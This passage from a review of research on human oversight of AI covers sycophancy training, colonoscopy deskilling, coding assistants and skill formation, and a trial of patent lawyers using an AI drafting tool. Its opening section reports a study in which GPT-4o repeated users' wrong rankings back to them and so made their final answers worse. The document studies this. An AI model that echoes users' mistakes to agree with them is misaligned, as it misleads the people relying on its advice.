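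Participants worked on two problems before the training and two after. Everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 learned general ways to write clearer prompts, and the other 32 learned ways to avoid sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

GPT-4o gave better advice to users whose initial rankings were better, and it recommended more wrong items to users who had chosen more wrong items themselves. Users' final rankings were worse when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes. If this holds elsewhere, domain experts would both start with fewer mistakes and get better advice.

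The difficulty of the problem may explain part of the pattern, since it could have led both the user and GPT-4o to choose wrong items even if neither had influenced the other. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model may repeat items because they appear in the conversation, without any tendency to please, though the result for the user is much the same.

The training against sycophancy made GPT-4o less likely to copy a user's ranking exactly. Its odds of putting a wrong item in the same position as the user were about three quarters lower than in the other group. But it repeated just as many of the wrong items overall. For example, if a user had wrongly ranked a mirror second, GPT-4o might have ranked it fourth, which would still be wrong. The users' final rankings were no more accurate.

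There is therefore no sign that the training made people better at rejecting bad advice, or even made them more suspicious of it. The study didn't record which suggestions people accepted and which they rejected, so it gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the study also can't show whether a basic warning is better than none. Experts might have got more from the training, since asking an AI for criticism is most useful to someone who can tell good criticism from bad.

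### Did endoscopists lose skill or stop looking?

Aids and incentives can help only if the overseer has some skill, and relying on AI might reduce that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to find any it misses. A doctor who became worse at finding growths without AI would therefore make more omission errors.

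Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

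All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging nearly 28 years in practice and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If they did get worse, expertise offered little protection. But they probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when working without the AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. If so, the doctors could still recognize adenomas but were checking less carefully, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

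The fall may also have little to do with AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, and other things changed between the periods besides the software. Poland suspended a screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but couldn't adjust for every difference between the periods.

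Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Faster withdrawals could therefore explain some of the difference. Zhou also notes that detection rates were low even at the start, compared with the 35% that American doctors now aim for. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

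The results with the software switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Busier clinics or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without the software. A loss of unaided skill could lower both rates only if the software failed to make up for it.

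Other evidence suggests the opposite. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. For now, the Polish results justify running a randomised trial, but not concluding that routine AI use makes experienced doctors worse.

### Skill that never forms

Beginners have little skill to lose, but they may fail to gain it if an AI does the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with professional software engineers learning to use a new library (a collection of ready-made code), randomly giving some of them an AI assistant. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish the work significantly faster.

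The average engineer with AI did 0.74 standard deviations worse than the average engineer without it, and so worse than about three quarters of that group. An engineer who hasn't learned how a library works is poorly equipped to notice when an AI misuses it. This differs from the problem in the colonoscopy study, because nothing suggests that these engineers lost programming skills they already had.

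How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who engaged with the material tended to learn, while those who delegated the work tended not to. But they chose these approaches themselves, and keen learners might have engaged more and scored higher with or without AI. The experiment also covered only one library. Over months of work, engineers might have returned to the parts they hadn't understood.

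A related experiment suggests that people may remember little of the work they delegate. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who used AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line. Someone who has forgotten their code will have more to reread when they return to fix a fault, though forgetting a line isn't the same as failing to see what is wrong with it.

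Good results with AI can hide a user's lack of skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems outside their expertise. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. A manager who saw only the finished work might have assigned them to check an AI's analyses.

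But learning with AI doesn't always go badly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most. An older experiment with beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no loss of skill when they had to program without the AI. So AI can evidently replace practice or support it, depending on how people use it.

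### Patent lawyers and a draft full of errors

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the most relevant trial in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* They recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and randomly assigned 90 to use InFlow, an experimental AI writing tool from Google, and 43 to work without it. After three months, they asked the lawyers to correct a faulty AI-written document.

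The tool improved the lawyers' drafts. Other lawyers, who didn't know who had used AI, scored the AI group's work 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved the most, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trial.

At the end, everyone reviewed a fictional patent application without using AI. The researchers had generated it with AI and filled it with errors of substance and style. Park explains that lawyers reviewing patent applications look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. A reader without legal training might see nothing wrong with them.

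Senior lawyers who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this review than senior lawyers who hadn't. Among junior lawyers, the two groups had the same average score, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the AI group had more high scores and more low ones.

Neither result shows a loss of skill. The junior lawyers who used AI wrote better drafts, but their unaided reviewing was about as good on average as that of the lawyers who had worked without it. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI stopped them from learning either.

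Even that conclusion is uncertain, because only 24 junior lawyers completed the review, and seven of them had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the seniors' gain. The apparent difference between junior and senior lawyers could also be due to chance.

The trial has other weaknesses. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished. The completion rates were similar (69% with AI and 67% without), but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Google paid for the research, and the firms did patent work for the company (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The lawyers also did the review only once, so we can't compare their scores with earlier ones to see how much any of them improved.

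The review scores reflect the markers' judgments of qualities such as technical accuracy, clarity and whether the patent would hold up in court, not the share of errors caught. A lawyer could have raised these scores by finding more errors or by writing better corrections. Needless changes might have lowered them, so the scores probably reflect more than suspicion, but they don't measure sensitivity separately.

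If the seniors' gain is real, it may have come from the practice they got at judging AI-written text during three months of working with the tool. A senior lawyer can recognise the fault in a badly worded claim and remember it, while a junior lawyer may accept the claim and learn nothing from it, or learn to write that way. People may therefore need some knowledge of the subject before practice at checking an AI's work can make them better at it.

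This would be a problem for law firms, which often judge junior lawyers by their drafts. In this trial, the lawyers whose drafts improved most with AI were the ones who showed no average improvement in reviewing without it. In an interview reported in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warned young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence". Their employers could be misled in the same way if they promote people to check AI-written work without first seeing how well they review without AI.
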